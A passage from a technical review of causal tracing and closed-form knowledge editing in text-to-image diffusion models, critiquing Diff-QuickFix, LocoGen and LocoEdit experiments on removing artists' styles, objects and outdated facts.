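A more serious problem with causal tracing in the U-Net is that the restored activations can carry over features of the partly denoised clean image, whether or not the layer has anything to do with knowledge of Van Gogh's style.

The result for style shows this most clearly. The first self-attention layer comes before any cross-attention layer, so at that point in a denoising step no text has entered the U-Net. If both runs begin with the same random noise, the layer's output at the first step is identical in both, and restoring it changes nothing. From the second step on, its output differs only because the latents differ, as the clean picture has begun to look like a Van Gogh. Whatever restoring this layer brings back must therefore come from the clean picture. The layer can't be where the model turns the words "Van Gogh" directly into a style.

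Guidance adds to the transfer because it combines two predictions, and the paper's equations use the restored network for both. One of these predictions uses no prompt, so a clean activation copied into it can contribute only information about the clean picture.

Basu and colleagues replaced the entire caption embedding with noise in all the cross-attention layers after the restored one. When they restored a residual layer from the second down-block, the object from the caption still appeared. They conclude that the activations of certain layers act as "signatures" of visual attributes, and that these can bypass the text completely. But since the later layers received no usable text, the simplest explanation is that the copied activations already contained the object's features. The evidence is sample images with a single causal layer, which is too little to show how general the effect is.

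Picture transfer would also help explain which layers tracing identified as causal. A residual layer adds a correction to its input, so its full output includes the contributions of earlier layers on the same path, whereas a cross-attention layer outputs only its own contribution. If the researchers copied the full outputs of residual layers, as the layer names suggest, they transferred far more of the clean run through those layers than through cross-attention layers. Activations in the last up-blocks are also close to the finished noise prediction, so restoring them at every step nearly replays the clean run. Meng and colleagues saw a similar effect in the last layers of GPT-2 XL and didn't treat it as evidence that those layers store facts.

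A control could separate the two explanations. At each step, one would run the clean prompt on the restored run's *own* latent and copy the activation from there. Both networks would then process the same picture, so only the text could make their activations differ. The first self-attention layer would then have no effect, and cross-attention would probably look more important than it did. It would also help to restore a layer at only some of the steps. *DreamReader* (Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) offers a toolkit for image generators that lets researchers choose both the layers and the steps of an intervention, and it describes causal analysis of these models as still fragmented.

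The differences between attributes are interesting under either explanation, because if copying one layer transfers brushwork and copying another transfers the vase, the layers represent different aspects of an image. But this only shows what the layers' activations contain, and someone who wants to edit weights needs to know what produces them. The text-encoder trace doesn't have this problem, because the encoder finishes running before image generation begins.

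### What noise does to a network

Both halves of the study corrupt the input with Gaussian noise, as did the original trace of GPT-2 XL. A network never receives such inputs in training, so its activations might fall far outside their usual range. A trace would then partly measure how well a layer repairs the disruption.

Zhang and Nanda compared noise with a gentler method, which replaces the subject with a similar one. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in", and they tested which activations from the first prompt change the answer from Rome back to Paris. They built 145 such pairs for GPT-2 XL. With noise, restoring the MLPs at the last subject token gave a clear peak around layer 16. With replacement, the peak hardly stood out. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. The middle-MLP result used as the standard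 of comparison for Stable Diffusion therefore depends on the kind of corruption.

They also examined how noise affects the model internally, using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Certain attention heads copy the right name to the end, and on clean sentences they put 0.58 of their attention on it. When the researchers swapped the names in the input, these heads behaved normally and attended to the other name. When they added noise instead, the heads split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. The researchers then restored the heads that normally direct the copying. On a scale where 1 is full recovery of the model's preference for the right name, this gave 1.04 after swapping names and 0.49 after adding noise.

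Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and they don't claim that results from noise are illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, replacement gave the sharper peak. They tested language models of up to 6 billion parameters and no image generators, but one could easily try their recommendation in Stable Diffusion by replacing "Van Gogh" with another painter whose name has the same number of tokens. Each image's score would be its similarity to the original caption minus its similarity to the replacement. The subtraction would remove most of the similarity that comes from drawing the right object and leave the difference in style. Their preferred measure for language models similarly compares the right answer with a specific wrong one.

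### Layers that matter only together

Restoring one layer at a time also assumes that the effect of a layer doesn't depend much on the others. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, work out what happens when it does. There are two ways to test a component. One can restore it in a corrupted run, as in causal tracing, or corrupt it in a clean run. Let $Y$ be the score of the output. The interaction is the difference between the two effects:

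$$\text{INT}=\big[Y_{\text{clean}}-Y_{\text{clean, one corrupted}}\big]-\big[Y_{\text{corrupted, one restored}}-Y_{\text{corrupted}}\big].$$

A model with two layers shows why the tests can disagree. Let the score be 1 if the style appears fully and 0 if it doesn't appear:

| How the two layers combine | Restore one in a corrupted run | Corrupt one in a clean run | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
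| The style needs both | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Either one is enough | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Each contributes half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Restoring one layer at a time fails to identify two layers that produce a style only in combination. If either layer is enough on its own, restoration identifies both, even though the model could lose one of them without losing the style.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that restoration gives the "pure" effect through the component, without the interaction. Pearl originally defined the indirect effect this way, with the drug withheld and the aspirin given. Corrupting a component in a clean run, the more common test in language models today, includes the interaction in the estimate. The tracing of Stable Diffusion uses restoration, which has the advantage of excluding the interaction but misses components that need others to be active.

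GPT-2 small shows this drawback on the sentences about John and Mary. Nine attention heads that detect repeated words and pass on their positions all rank among the top 26 of 144 when the researchers corrupt heads one by one, but only one of the nine does when they restore heads instead. Conversely, restoring one of the name-copying heads improves the model's preference for the right name by 2.58, more than restoring any other head, but corrupting it reduces that preference by only 0.29. Over several tasks and models, the correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.10 to 0.996. It was high when the clean and corrupted prompts were nearly the same and lower when they differed more. This suggests that the rankings may agree poorly under noise, which can change the activations a great deal, though these experiments didn't include image generators.

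In Stable Diffusion, cross-attention is an extreme case of layers that matter together. With the same starting noise, the clean and corrupted runs differ only in their token vectors, which enter the U-Net only through its 16 cross-attention layers. Restoring the outputs of all 16 at every step would therefore reproduce the clean image exactly. Almost none of the layers passed the test when restored one at a time, because the other 15 were still supplying the corrupted text. So the surprising finding about cross-attention is weak evidence about whether those layers matter.

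A causal state in the U-Net is a layer that can restore the content on its own, so finding several doesn't show that the knowledge is distributed in the sense that each layer holds a piece of it. The layers could be backups for one another, or successive steps in one pathway, where clean information at any step is enough. Corrupting single layers in a clean run would help distinguish these cases, since losing a necessary step does much more harm than losing a backup.

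*Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes to search for the set of at most $S$ components with the largest joint effect. Ordinary tracing is the case $S=1$. The search would take a lot of computation for an image generator. One pass over all 70 U-Net layers and the 1,344 captions for the four main attributes requires about 94,000 images, and trying every pair of layers would require more than three million.

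*On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024), a later paper from the group that did the Stable Diffusion study, found that causal tracing failed to pinpoint knowledge in newer generators such as Stable Diffusion XL. It introduced a different method for locating it.

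## Diff-QuickFix: editing the layer that tracing found

Diff-QuickFix edits only the first self-attention layer of Stable Diffusion's text encoder, leaving the other 23 layers and the whole U-Net unchanged. Basu and colleagues reasoned that if the text encoder holds its visual knowledge in one place, an editor should only have to change the weights there. They also tried the same edit at the self-attention layers that tracing had ruled out, to check whether the location matters.

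### From two captions to a new matrix

A self-attention layer has four weight matrices. Three produce queries, keys and values, as in cross-attention, but all from the prompt's own tokens. The fourth, $W_{out}$, transforms the values after attention has mixed them. Diff-QuickFix changes only $W_{out}$. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 this matrix is 768 × 768, or about 590,000 weights, a quarter of the size of the MLP matrix that ReFACT edits.

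The user supplies pairs of captions. To remove Van Gogh's style, the pair is "Van Gogh" and "Painting". The encoder processes the first caption, and the vector that reaches $W_{out}$ at the last subject token, "Gogh", becomes the edit key $k$. The encoder then processes the second caption, and whatever the original matrix $W'_{out}$ outputs at "Painting" becomes the edit value $v$. For several such pairs, numbered by $i$, the method minimizes TIME's objective with $W_{out}$ in place of a cross-attention matrix, so the solution has the same form:

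$$W_{out}=\Big(\lambda W'_{out}+\sum_i v_ik_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(\lambda I+\sum_i k_ik_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}.$$

Diff-QuickFix computes the edit value directly from the target caption at the same layer, without optimizing it. ReFACT optimizes the value to move the encoder's final output toward the target. Diff-QuickFix doesn't check the encoder's final output, so it relies on the assumption that the right output at this one layer will lead to the right picture.

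A small substitution shows what the edited layer does. Write $k^*$ for the vector that reaches $W_{out}$ at "Painting", so that $v=W'_{out}k^*$. For a single pair, the solution becomes

$$W_{out}=W'_{out}\left(I+\frac{(k^*-k)\,k^{\top}}{\lambda+\lVert k\rVert^2}\right).$$

The bracket first turns $k$ into a blend of $k$ and $k^*$, which is almost entirely $k^*$ when $\lambda$ is small, and the old matrix then processes the blend as usual. In the first layer, $k$ depends only on the embeddings and positions of "Van", "Gogh" and any earlier words, because no other layer has processed them yet. The edit therefore works much like a find-and-replace on the prompt, except that it is stored in the weights.

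Editing the matrix differs slightly from replacing the words, because the encoder adds each layer's output to that layer's input. The original embedding of "Gogh" therefore bypasses the edited matrix and reaches the later layers. If the style still disappears, those layers must depend much more on the attention output than on the original embedding.

| | TIME | ReFACT | Diff-QuickFix |
|---|---|---|---|
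| Weights edited | $W_K$ and $W_V$ in all 16 cross-attention layers | One MLP matrix in the text encoder | One self-attention matrix in the text encoder |
| Edit value | Read off the destination prompt | Found by gradient search | Read off the target caption |
| Choice of layer | From the architecture | From a search on validation data | From causal tracing |
| Time per edit | About 0.4 seconds | Up to two minutes | Under a second |

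### Styles, characters and heads of state

Basu and colleagues tested removal on five styles (Van Gogh, Monet, Salvador Dalí, Greg Rutkowski and Jeremy Mann) and five objects (cats, Grumpy Cat, Nemo, R2D2 and Snoopy). They compared Diff-QuickFix with ESD and Concept Ablation, two methods from 2023 that fine-tune the U-Net. All three methods lowered the CLIP score between the images and the removed concept by similar amounts.

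The paper describes Diff-QuickFix as 1,000 times faster than the fine-tuning methods. Its chart of editing times shows 1 second for Diff-QuickFix and about 6 and 6.5 minutes for the others, which makes Diff-QuickFix 360 to 390 times faster. To be 1,000 times faster than a six-minute edit, it would have to take about 0.36 seconds, which is consistent with "under a second". The speed comes from solving an equation instead of training, and TIME, which doesn't use tracing, was about as fast. Diff-QuickFix also needs no training images, whereas the fine-tuning methods first have to generate some.

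The comparison doesn't include TIME, UCE or ReFACT, although Basu and colleagues cite all three and describe UCE and ReFACT as concurrent work. Their results therefore can't show whether an editor guided by tracing does better than a closed-form editor that chooses its weights in some other way.

Diff-QuickFix can also update facts. The team used it to change five: the US president, the US vice president, the British monarch, the president of Brazil and the captain of England's Test cricket team. For facts such as the US presidency, the CLIP score between the images and a caption stating the outdated fact (Donald Trump as president) fell from 0.28 to 0.23, while the score for the new fact (Joe Biden as president, which was true until January 2025) rose from 0.22 to 0.29.

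Because the equation sums over caption pairs, one solution can cover many edits. The team removed all ten styles and objects at once, and the CLIP scores were similar to those after single edits. In the sample images, prompts about R2D2 produced generic robots. In a larger test, they removed the styles of 50 artists, taken from a public list of artists Stable Diffusion can imitate. The average CLIP score between the images and the artists' names fell from 0.29 to 0.21.

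They also tested whether edits damaged neighbouring concepts by removing each of the ten concepts separately and generating images of the other nine. The scores between these images and the original captions were essentially unchanged. In their samples, a model edited to remove Van Gogh's style could still imitate Monet.

Most of these neighbours are not very close, though. Snoopy and Salvador Dalí have little in common, so this was an easier test than TIMED's. The closest pair is "cat" and "grumpy cat", which end in the same token. But a grumpy cat is a cat, so it isn't clear whether a model edited to remove cats should still generate one.

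The neighbour check also covered only one removal at a time. Diff-QuickFix has no list of concepts to preserve, and TIME, which uses the same equation, lost much of its specificity when it made many edits at once. Removing 50 artists could well have changed the styles of artists who weren't meant to be removed.

### How much a CLIP score shows

The only numbers Basu and colleagues report for these edits are CLIP scores and running times. When an edit removes a concept, they count a low CLIP score between the generated images and that concept as success. But the score would also fall if the edited model produced noise or drew a bicycle instead of a painting. The sample images make a general breakdown unlikely, but they don't show how often an edit fails.

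It is also hard to know what score to expect once a style is gone. A landscape by no particular artist will still have some similarity to the words "Claude Monet", because CLIP associates his name with landscapes. If such a picture scores 0.21, a drop from 0.29 to 0.21 means the edit has removed the style completely, but if it scores 0.15, the same drop means the edit has removed only part of it. Measuring this baseline requires images from the unedited model for the same prompts without the artists' names.

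The presidential edit partly supplies a reference of this kind. Before the edit, the images mostly showed the wrong person for the Biden caption, and they scored 0.22 with it. After the edit, the images scored 0.23 with the Trump caption, so the outdated fact fell almost to the level of a mismatched name. They scored 0.29 with the Biden caption, slightly higher than the Trump caption had scored before the edit. This is better evidence than a low score alone, because a broken model would not plausibly lower one score and raise the other. It still doesn't show how many individual images have the right face.

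Averages can hide failures too. If the edit lowered 45 of the 50 artists' scores to 0.20 and left the other five at 0.29, the average would be 0.209, which rounds to the reported 0.21. An artist who wanted her style removed couldn't tell from that average whether she was one of the five. The neighbour check has the same weakness when it averages over nine concepts, because a drop of 0.08 for one concept would lower the average by less than 0.01.

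Basu and colleagues used human judgments to set their CLIP-score threshold for tracing. They don't describe doing the same for the edits, where it would have been just as useful.

### The same edit at layers 1 to 11

As a control, Basu and colleagues also applied the edit to each of the encoder's other self-attention layers, numbered 1 to 11. They removed styles and objects and updated facts at each layer, then measured the CLIP score between the images and the original concept. The score dropped at layer 0, which tracing had identified, but stayed high at the other eleven. In sample images, the layer-0 edit replaced R2D2 with a generic robot, while edits at other layers gave pictures much like those of the unedited model.

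The control adds to the evidence from the trace because the edit changes an output in an otherwise clean run, whereas the trace restored one in a corrupted run. These two kinds of test can give different results, but here both point to the first layer.

Basu and colleagues conclude that finding the causal state is particularly important for targeted editing. That fairly describes what happened with this edit, but, as with the trace, the causal layer's early position offers a simpler explanation than storage. By the time the prompt reaches self-attention layer 5, ten earlier layers have added their outputs to the vector at "Gogh", and five rounds of attention have passed information about the name to later tokens. Replacing layer 5's output removes none of this, so an edit there could fail even if that layer held part of what the encoder knows about Van Gogh.

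Edit strength may also have varied between layers. As with TIME, the same $\lambda$ weakens an edit more when the edit key is shorter. If the team used one $\lambda$ for every layer and the later layers had shorter keys, those layers received weaker edits. Choosing $\lambda$ separately for each layer would rule this out.

ReFACT is the clearest evidence against a general conclusion. It edits the same encoder, and its efficacy was at least 90% at every layer from 0 to 10. Two differences could explain this:

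- ReFACT changes an MLP matrix, and the control covered only self-attention. The encoder's 12 MLP layers, including the one directly after the causal state, were not part of it.
- ReFACT optimizes its edit value. The search can find a vector strong enough to outweigh what earlier layers have already added, while Diff-QuickFix can only insert the output that the layer normally gives for the target caption.

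Two further experiments would separate these explanations. One would search for an optimized edit value at $W_{out}$ in a later layer, and the other would insert a read-off value into an MLP. If the optimized value worked at layer 5, the failures in the control would come from how Diff-QuickFix chooses its values, and would be weak evidence of where the encoder stores knowledge. ReFACT's results make this outcome quite plausible.

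Someone who only wants a working edit doesn't strictly need tracing. An edit takes about a second, so they could try all 12 self-attention layers, generate a few images for each and keep the best edit. The control is essentially this search, and it finds layer 0 without tracing.

The team also edited the first self-attention layer of the larger encoder in Stable Diffusion 2.1. They describe the results as initial and show sample images in which Van Gogh's style, Monet's style and R2D2 no longer appear. They don't report the comparison across layers for this model.

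### Ways around the edit

In their discussion of limitations, Basu and colleagues tested whether prompts that avoid Van Gogh's exact name could still produce his style after the edit. The edit still worked for the misspelling "van gog" and for the descriptions "tormented Dutch artist" and "Dutch artist with one ear". It failed for "Starry night painting", which they attribute to the prompt sharing no tokens with "Van Gogh".

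But "tormented Dutch artist" shares no token with Van Gogh's name either. Perhaps the unedited model only weakly connects that description with him, so the edit had little to remove. *The Starry Night* is one of the most reproduced paintings in the world, and the model can probably produce it from the title alone. A fair test of paraphrases would include only those that produce the style before the edit.

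The researchers expect that editing several phrases together would handle such cases. That may work for a famous title, but someone has to think of every phrase in advance, and some prompts don't name the concept at all. After they mapped "Eiffel Tower" to "Taj Mahal", prompts about the scenery of Paris still produced the Eiffel Tower. The U-Net can evidently still draw the tower, and the word "Paris" is enough to make it do so.

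Basu and colleagues acknowledge that the edit leaves the concept in the U-Net, and that an optimized prompt might therefore still bring it out. They did not test this kind of attack. They also point out that someone with access to the weights could fine-tune the text encoder on Van Gogh's paintings and their captions until the style returned. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, it would be easier to copy the original $W_{out}$ back into the model, since the original weights are public.

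## LocoGen and LocoEdit: localization in later U-Net models

Diff-QuickFix depends on the single causal state in Stable Diffusion's text encoder, so it only suits models that have one. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (ICML 2024), Basu, Rezaei and colleagues repeated the tracing on newer models and found no such state in Stable Diffusion XL or DeepFloyd. They replaced tracing with LocoGen, which searches for a few cross-attention layers that control a style, object or fact. Their editor, LocoEdit, then changes only those layers.

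### Where tracing stopped working

Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 each have one CLIP-type text encoder, and causal tracing found a single causal state in each. Stable Diffusion XL has two such encoders, and DeepFloyd uses T5, a language model trained only on text. No single encoder state stood out in either model. The researchers concluded that a unique causal state arises only when a CLIP encoder is the model's sole text encoder.

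For Stable Diffusion XL, a simpler explanation may be that each text encoder has a causal state in its first layer and the trace missed both. If the researchers corrupted the input to both encoders and restored one layer at a time, the other encoder's output was still corrupted. Restoring the two first layers together would test this, but the team doesn't report trying it.

T5's attention runs in both directions, which creates a different difficulty. Noise on "Van Gogh" can reach the earlier word "house" in the first layer, whereas in CLIP it reaches only later tokens. Restoring one token in T5 therefore leaves more of the prompt corrupted.

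The researchers also traced the U-Nets, with 70 layers in Stable Diffusion 2.1, 227 in XL and 163 in DeepFloyd. Version 2.1 had many causal layers, like its predecessor. In XL only about 5% of the layers (roughly 11) were causal, and DeepFloyd had no strong causal state at all. These results don't help much with editing. If several layers can each restore the content, the team argues, an editing method would have to change all of them, and many contain nonlinear steps that rule out a closed-form solution.

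### Swapping the prompt in a few layers

LocoGen changes the text that some of the cross-attention layers receive. In normal use they all receive the same token vectors. To find the layers that control Van Gogh's style, the researchers take "A house in the style of Van Gogh" as the original prompt, with vectors $c$, and "a painting" as the target prompt, with vectors $c'$. The search then runs as follows:

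1. Choose a window size $m$, starting with one layer.
2. For each window of $m$ adjacent cross-attention layers, generate an image from the same starting noise. Layers in the window compute their attention keys and values from $c'$, and all the others use $c$.
3. Compute the CLIP score between each image and its original prompt, and average over a set of prompts. The window with the lowest average is the candidate.
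4. If that average isn't below a chosen threshold, increase $m$ and repeat.

A low score should mean the house no longer looks like a Van Gogh. For facts, the researchers measure similarity to the target prompt, such as "Joe Biden", and choose the window with the highest average similarity.

LocoGen considers only adjacent layers, which keeps the search small. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 cross-attention layers, so there are 15 windows of two layers but 120 possible pairs. Stable Diffusion XL has 70, so there are 66 windows of five but about 12 million possible sets of five. But LocoGen can't find two distant layers that control a style together.

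The team searched for $m$ more narrowly than the algorithm suggests. For style in Stable Diffusion 1.5, they fixed the start at layer 8 and widened the window from one layer to nine. The CLIP score stopped falling after two layers, so they chose $m=2$. For the other models, they tried only window sizes that covered a similar share of the layers.

Tracing the U-Net copied activations from a partly finished clean picture, which was its worst problem. LocoGen avoids this because its queries always come from the current run's own latent. It also replaces text with other text instead of noise, although the U-Net was never trained with two different prompts going to different layers.

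Restoring a cross-attention layer mostly failed to recover content in the earlier traces, but LocoGen could still identify cross-attention layers that matter. If a style needs several layers at once, restoring one won't recover it, but removing the style's name from the text input to two of them can be enough to lose it.

### Is this a direct effect?

The team describes LocoGen as measuring the direct effect of layers, in contrast to the indirect effects that tracing measures. Write $Y(a,b)$ for the CLIP score when the window receives prompt $a$ and the other layers receive prompt $b$. LocoGen then measures

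$$Y(c',c)-Y(c,c).$$

The definitions that Pearl gave compare a treatment $x$ with a baseline $x^*$, where $Z$ is an intermediate variable, or mediator. His natural indirect effect is

$$\mathbb E[Y\mid x^*,Z_x]-\mathbb E[Y\mid x^*],$$

where $Z_x$ is the value the mediator would take under the treatment. As in the aspirin example, only the mediator responds to the treatment. If the original prompt is the baseline, the target prompt the treatment, and the window's attention keys and values the mediator, this is exactly what LocoGen computes. In Pearl's terms it is an indirect effect.

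The label can be justified by choosing a different mediator. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains that the natural direct effect covers all the pathways that don't go through the mediator. If the mediator is all the cross-attention layers outside the window, the text's only remaining route is through the window, so the direct effect is the same number as before.

That reading is strained, though. A layer's direct effect on the picture usually means its effect with later layers held fixed, since Pearl describes measuring a direct effect by holding all intermediate variables constant. LocoGen lets the later layers respond, so once the window changes the latent, every later layer and denoising step works with a different picture. "Direct" probably just means that the researchers intervene on the layer's own input.

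A companion test would send "Van Gogh" only to the window and "a painting" to all the other layers, then compute $Y(c,c')-Y(c',c')$. If the style appeared, those few layers would be sufficient as well as necessary for producing it. The team reports only the removal test, which would miss a layer whose loss other layers can make up for.

### The layers that control style, objects and facts

The table shows the first layer of each window that LocoGen selected:

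| Model | Cross-attention layers | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| OpenJourney | 16 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 70 | 45 | 15 | 45 |
| DeepFloyd | 22 | 12 or 16 | 3 | 6 or 12 |

The paper gives inconsistent window sizes for Stable Diffusion XL. The main text gives three layers for style and facts and five for objects. A figure caption gives three for style but five for facts, and an appendix gives five for the model as a whole. Even the largest XL window covers only 7% of the model's cross-attention layers. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the main text gives two layers for style, but the caption gives three.

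Anyone reproducing the search also has to work out how the layers are numbered. For XL, the team's list starts at zero, which puts layer 45 in the up-blocks of the U-Net and layer 15 in the down-blocks. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, a window of nine layers starting at layer 8 fits into 16 layers only if the count starts at one. Layers 6 and 7 would then be the last cross-attention layer of the down-blocks and the one in the mid-block, and layers 8 and 9 would be the first two of the up-blocks. If the count starts at zero, both pairs move one layer later.

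OpenJourney was fine-tuned on images from the commercial generator Midjourney, and its windows match those of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The team takes this as a sign that the locations depend more on architecture than on training data. But fine-tuning starts from weights that already work, so there may have been little reason for the locations to change. Stable Diffusion 2.1 has a similar U-Net but a different text encoder, and other layers control its objects and facts. Training the same architecture from scratch on different data would be a better test.

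In DeepFloyd, the location depended on the prompt. The window started at layer 6 for "The British Monarch" and layer 12 for "The President of the United States". For styles, it started at layer 12 for Van Gogh and layer 16 for Monet. There is no general "style layer", so an editor would have to repeat the search for each concept.

### What 92.58% means

To check LocoGen's choices, five people rated 132 pairs of images, 33 from each model except DeepFloyd. Each pair showed the original image and the image generated with the target prompt in the selected window. For styles, they rated how much the style had decreased, from 1 (not removed) to 5 (maximally removed).

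The paper reports a verification rate of 92.58%, which is the share of ratings above 1. It therefore counts a 2, the smallest change the scale allows, as a success. Stricter thresholds give lower percentages, especially for style:

| Attribute | 2 or more | 3 or more | 4 or more | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 90.3 | 63.6 | 37.5 | 13.9 |
| Objects | 92.2 | 81.1 | 62.2 | 39.4 |
| Facts | 100.0 | 95.8 | 86.7 | 59.2 |

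About 53% of all ratings were 4 or 5. By model, the share was highest for OpenJourney (62%) and lowest for Stable Diffusion 2.1 (43%).

The figures for facts are impressive, but they come from only two prompts, the monarch and the president. The raters also knew which image had been altered, and when asked whether a style had decreased, they might well have given a 2 to any image that looked somewhat different. The paper mentions no comparison pairs made with other windows, so the study shows that the selected windows affect the image, but not how much better they are than the others.

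### From a temporary swap to a permanent edit

LocoGen's swap affects only one generation. LocoEdit makes a similar change permanent by applying TIME's closed-form equation to $W_K$ and $W_V$ in the selected window. Unlike TIME, it pairs only the last subject token of each original prompt with that of the target prompt. It also edits fewer matrices than TIME, four instead of 32 in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.01 for every model.

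LocoEdit removed styles, changed trademarked characters such as Snoopy, and updated the British monarch in Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL and in OpenJourney. CLIP scores for style fell more in 1.5 and OpenJourney than in 2.1 and XL. Factual updates worked about equally well in all four models.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the team compared LocoEdit with Diff-QuickFix and with the two fine-tuning methods from the Diff-QuickFix experiments. LocoEdit performed about as well as these methods on styles and slightly worse on objects. On facts, it did better than Diff-QuickFix, the only other method tested. The researchers explain the object result by saying that LocoEdit tends to change only some of a character's features. They consider these partial changes enough to remove what is trademarked.

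The LocoEdit paper also applies Diff-QuickFix to Stable Diffusion 2.1 and shows factual edits, about the monarch and the president, that failed with Diff-QuickFix but succeeded with LocoEdit. So even in a model whose encoder has a single causal state, editing at that state didn't always work.

To look for general damage, they generated images for 320 ordinary prompts, which placed 80 objects in four locations such as a beach or a forest. The unedited model had a CLIP score of 30.04:

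| Editor | After a style edit | After an object edit |
|---|---|---|
| Diff-QuickFix | 29.61 | 29.32 |
| LocoEdit | 29.99 | 29.40 |

Both editors did little harm on this measure, and LocoEdit did slightly less after style edits. The prompts don't test whether removing Van Gogh's style also damages related styles, such as Gauguin's.

The researchers also say that editing the selected window is better than editing every cross-attention layer. Their evidence is three sets of sample images for objects and facts, in which the edit at layer 6 gave the right picture and the edit across all layers sometimes didn't. They make a weaker claim on the conference poster for *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, that updating all layers sometimes leads to incorrect results, and this fits the evidence better. They give no success rates, and TIME's edits to all 16 layers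 had mostly worked on its own dataset.

Even a large difference between the two edits wouldn't show that LocoGen had picked the right layers. An edit to two layers changes far less of the model than an edit to 16, so it may do less harm whichever two layers it changes. The comparison lacks an edit to two adjacent layers that LocoGen didn't select.

### Switching off neurons

The team then looked within layers at individual neurons, their term for the entries of an attention key or value. Each key and value has 1,280 neurons in the windows that control style in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They collected last-subject-token vectors from prompts with an artist's name and from the same prompts without one, and passed both sets through the key and value matrices. For each neuron, they computed a z-score, which measures how far apart the two sets of activations are relative to their spread. They then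 switched off the neurons with the largest scores during generation.

Switching off 50 neurons, or about 4%, visibly weakened the styles of Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso, and switching off 100 weakened them further. CLIP scores fell accordingly. Image quality also fell as more neurons were switched off, probably because the same neurons help to represent other things.

The researchers conclude that knowledge about a style can be localized to a few neurons, but their argument has two gaps. They don't report switching off 50 or 100 neurons at random, so some of the loss of style could come from general damage to the layer. They also measured the effect only on the artist being removed. LocoEdit's equation targets the vector for "Gogh", but a switched-off neuron is off for every prompt, so the model might also produce worse imitations of Monet or worse photographs.

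### Why the edit failed on DeepFloyd

LocoGen found windows of layers in DeepFloyd, but editing them with LocoEdit made the model produce pictures with no recognizable relation to the prompt. The researchers suspect that DeepFloyd's T5 text encoder is the cause.

LocoEdit assumes that the last subject token carries the concept. This makes some sense for CLIP, where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. T5's attention runs in both directions, so in a prompt like "a house in the style of Van Gogh", both "house" and "style" can take in information about Van Gogh. Attention maps from T5's last layer show substantial weights from tokens to later words. LocoGen avoids the problem because it swaps the vectors of the entire prompt, while LocoEdit redirects only one and leaves the others, which still carry information about the artist. The researchers expect that redirecting every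 token would destroy too much other information.

This can explain an incomplete edit, but it doesn't fully explain what happened. If "house" and "style" still carried information about Van Gogh, the edited model should have kept drawing Van Goghs. It drew nonsense instead, so the edit must have damaged the outputs for other tokens. One possible cause is overlap between token vectors. As the worked example for TIME showed, an edit shifts the output for every other input in proportion to that input's dot product with the edited vector. If T5's token vectors have a large component in common, redirecting "Gogh" would shift the outputs for the whole prompt. The paper doesn't report these dot products, though they would be easy to measure.

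### Where the prompt's information sits

A later study, *Padding Tone* (2025), examined which tokens matter in more detail by testing whether image generators use the padding tokens at the end of a short prompt. These tokens have no meaning of their own but can pick up information from the words before them.

The researchers encoded each full prompt and, separately, a sequence of only padding. They then combined the resulting vectors in two ways. One version kept the vectors for the prompt's words and took its padding vectors from the padding-only sequence. The other kept the padding vectors encoded with the prompt and replaced the word vectors with ones from the padding-only sequence. If the second version still produces an image that matches the prompt, the padding must carry the prompt's content. They used 500 new prompts with ten images each.

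The results depended on whether the developers trained the text encoder along with the image generator. In Stable Diffusion 2, 3 and XL and in FLUX, the encoder was frozen during this training. In these models, the words alone gave essentially the same CLIP scores as the full prompt, and the padding alone scored almost as low as an empty prompt. The developers of two other generators trained the encoder too. In one of these, which combines the language model LLaMA with a U-Net, images from the padding alone matched the prompt better than those from the words alone. Most of the information was in the first fifth of the padding.

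FLUX's frozen encoders include a T5, whose padding tokens still held little information after encoding. This suggests a correction to the account of DeepFloyd by Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, who write that tokens *beyond* the last subject token contribute essential information. In "A house in the style of Van Gogh", only an end marker and padding follow "Gogh". If DeepFloyd's T5 behaves like FLUX's, little of the information missing from "Gogh" is in the padding, and more of it is probably in earlier words such as "house" and "style".

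The study also found that CLIP's end-of-sequence token can nearly replace the whole prompt, which is awkward for edits to CLIP-based models. When the researchers kept only that token's vector and replaced everything else with clean padding, the CLIP score fell from 0.33 to 0.31 for Stable Diffusion 2 and from 0.34 to 0.30 for XL.

So the last subject token is far from the only one that carries the concept, even in the models where LocoEdit works. LocoEdit's equation leaves out the end-of-sequence vector, yet that vector passes through the same edited matrices and can apparently convey Van Gogh's style to the U-Net without the "Gogh" vector. The two vectors may be similar enough for the edit to affect both, or the selected layers may rely more on the name when it is present. Adding a second pair to the equation for the end-of-sequence token, as TIME already does, would show whether the current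 edit fails to remove part of the style.

In FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, padding becomes useful after text encoding. These models process text and image vectors together in shared attention layers, so the text vectors change as the picture forms. To test whether this matters, the researchers repeated the replacement in FLUX before every attention block at every denoising step. Images generated from the padding alone had a CLIP score of 0.22 with the prompt, compared with 0.33 for the full prompt and 0.10 for clean padding. For "a cozy living room with a raccoon napping on the couch", the padding alone produced a cosy-looking picture that didn't match the rest of the description. An editor who examines only the text encoder's output would miss almost all the information these tokens later carry.

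## Editing many concepts while sparing the rest

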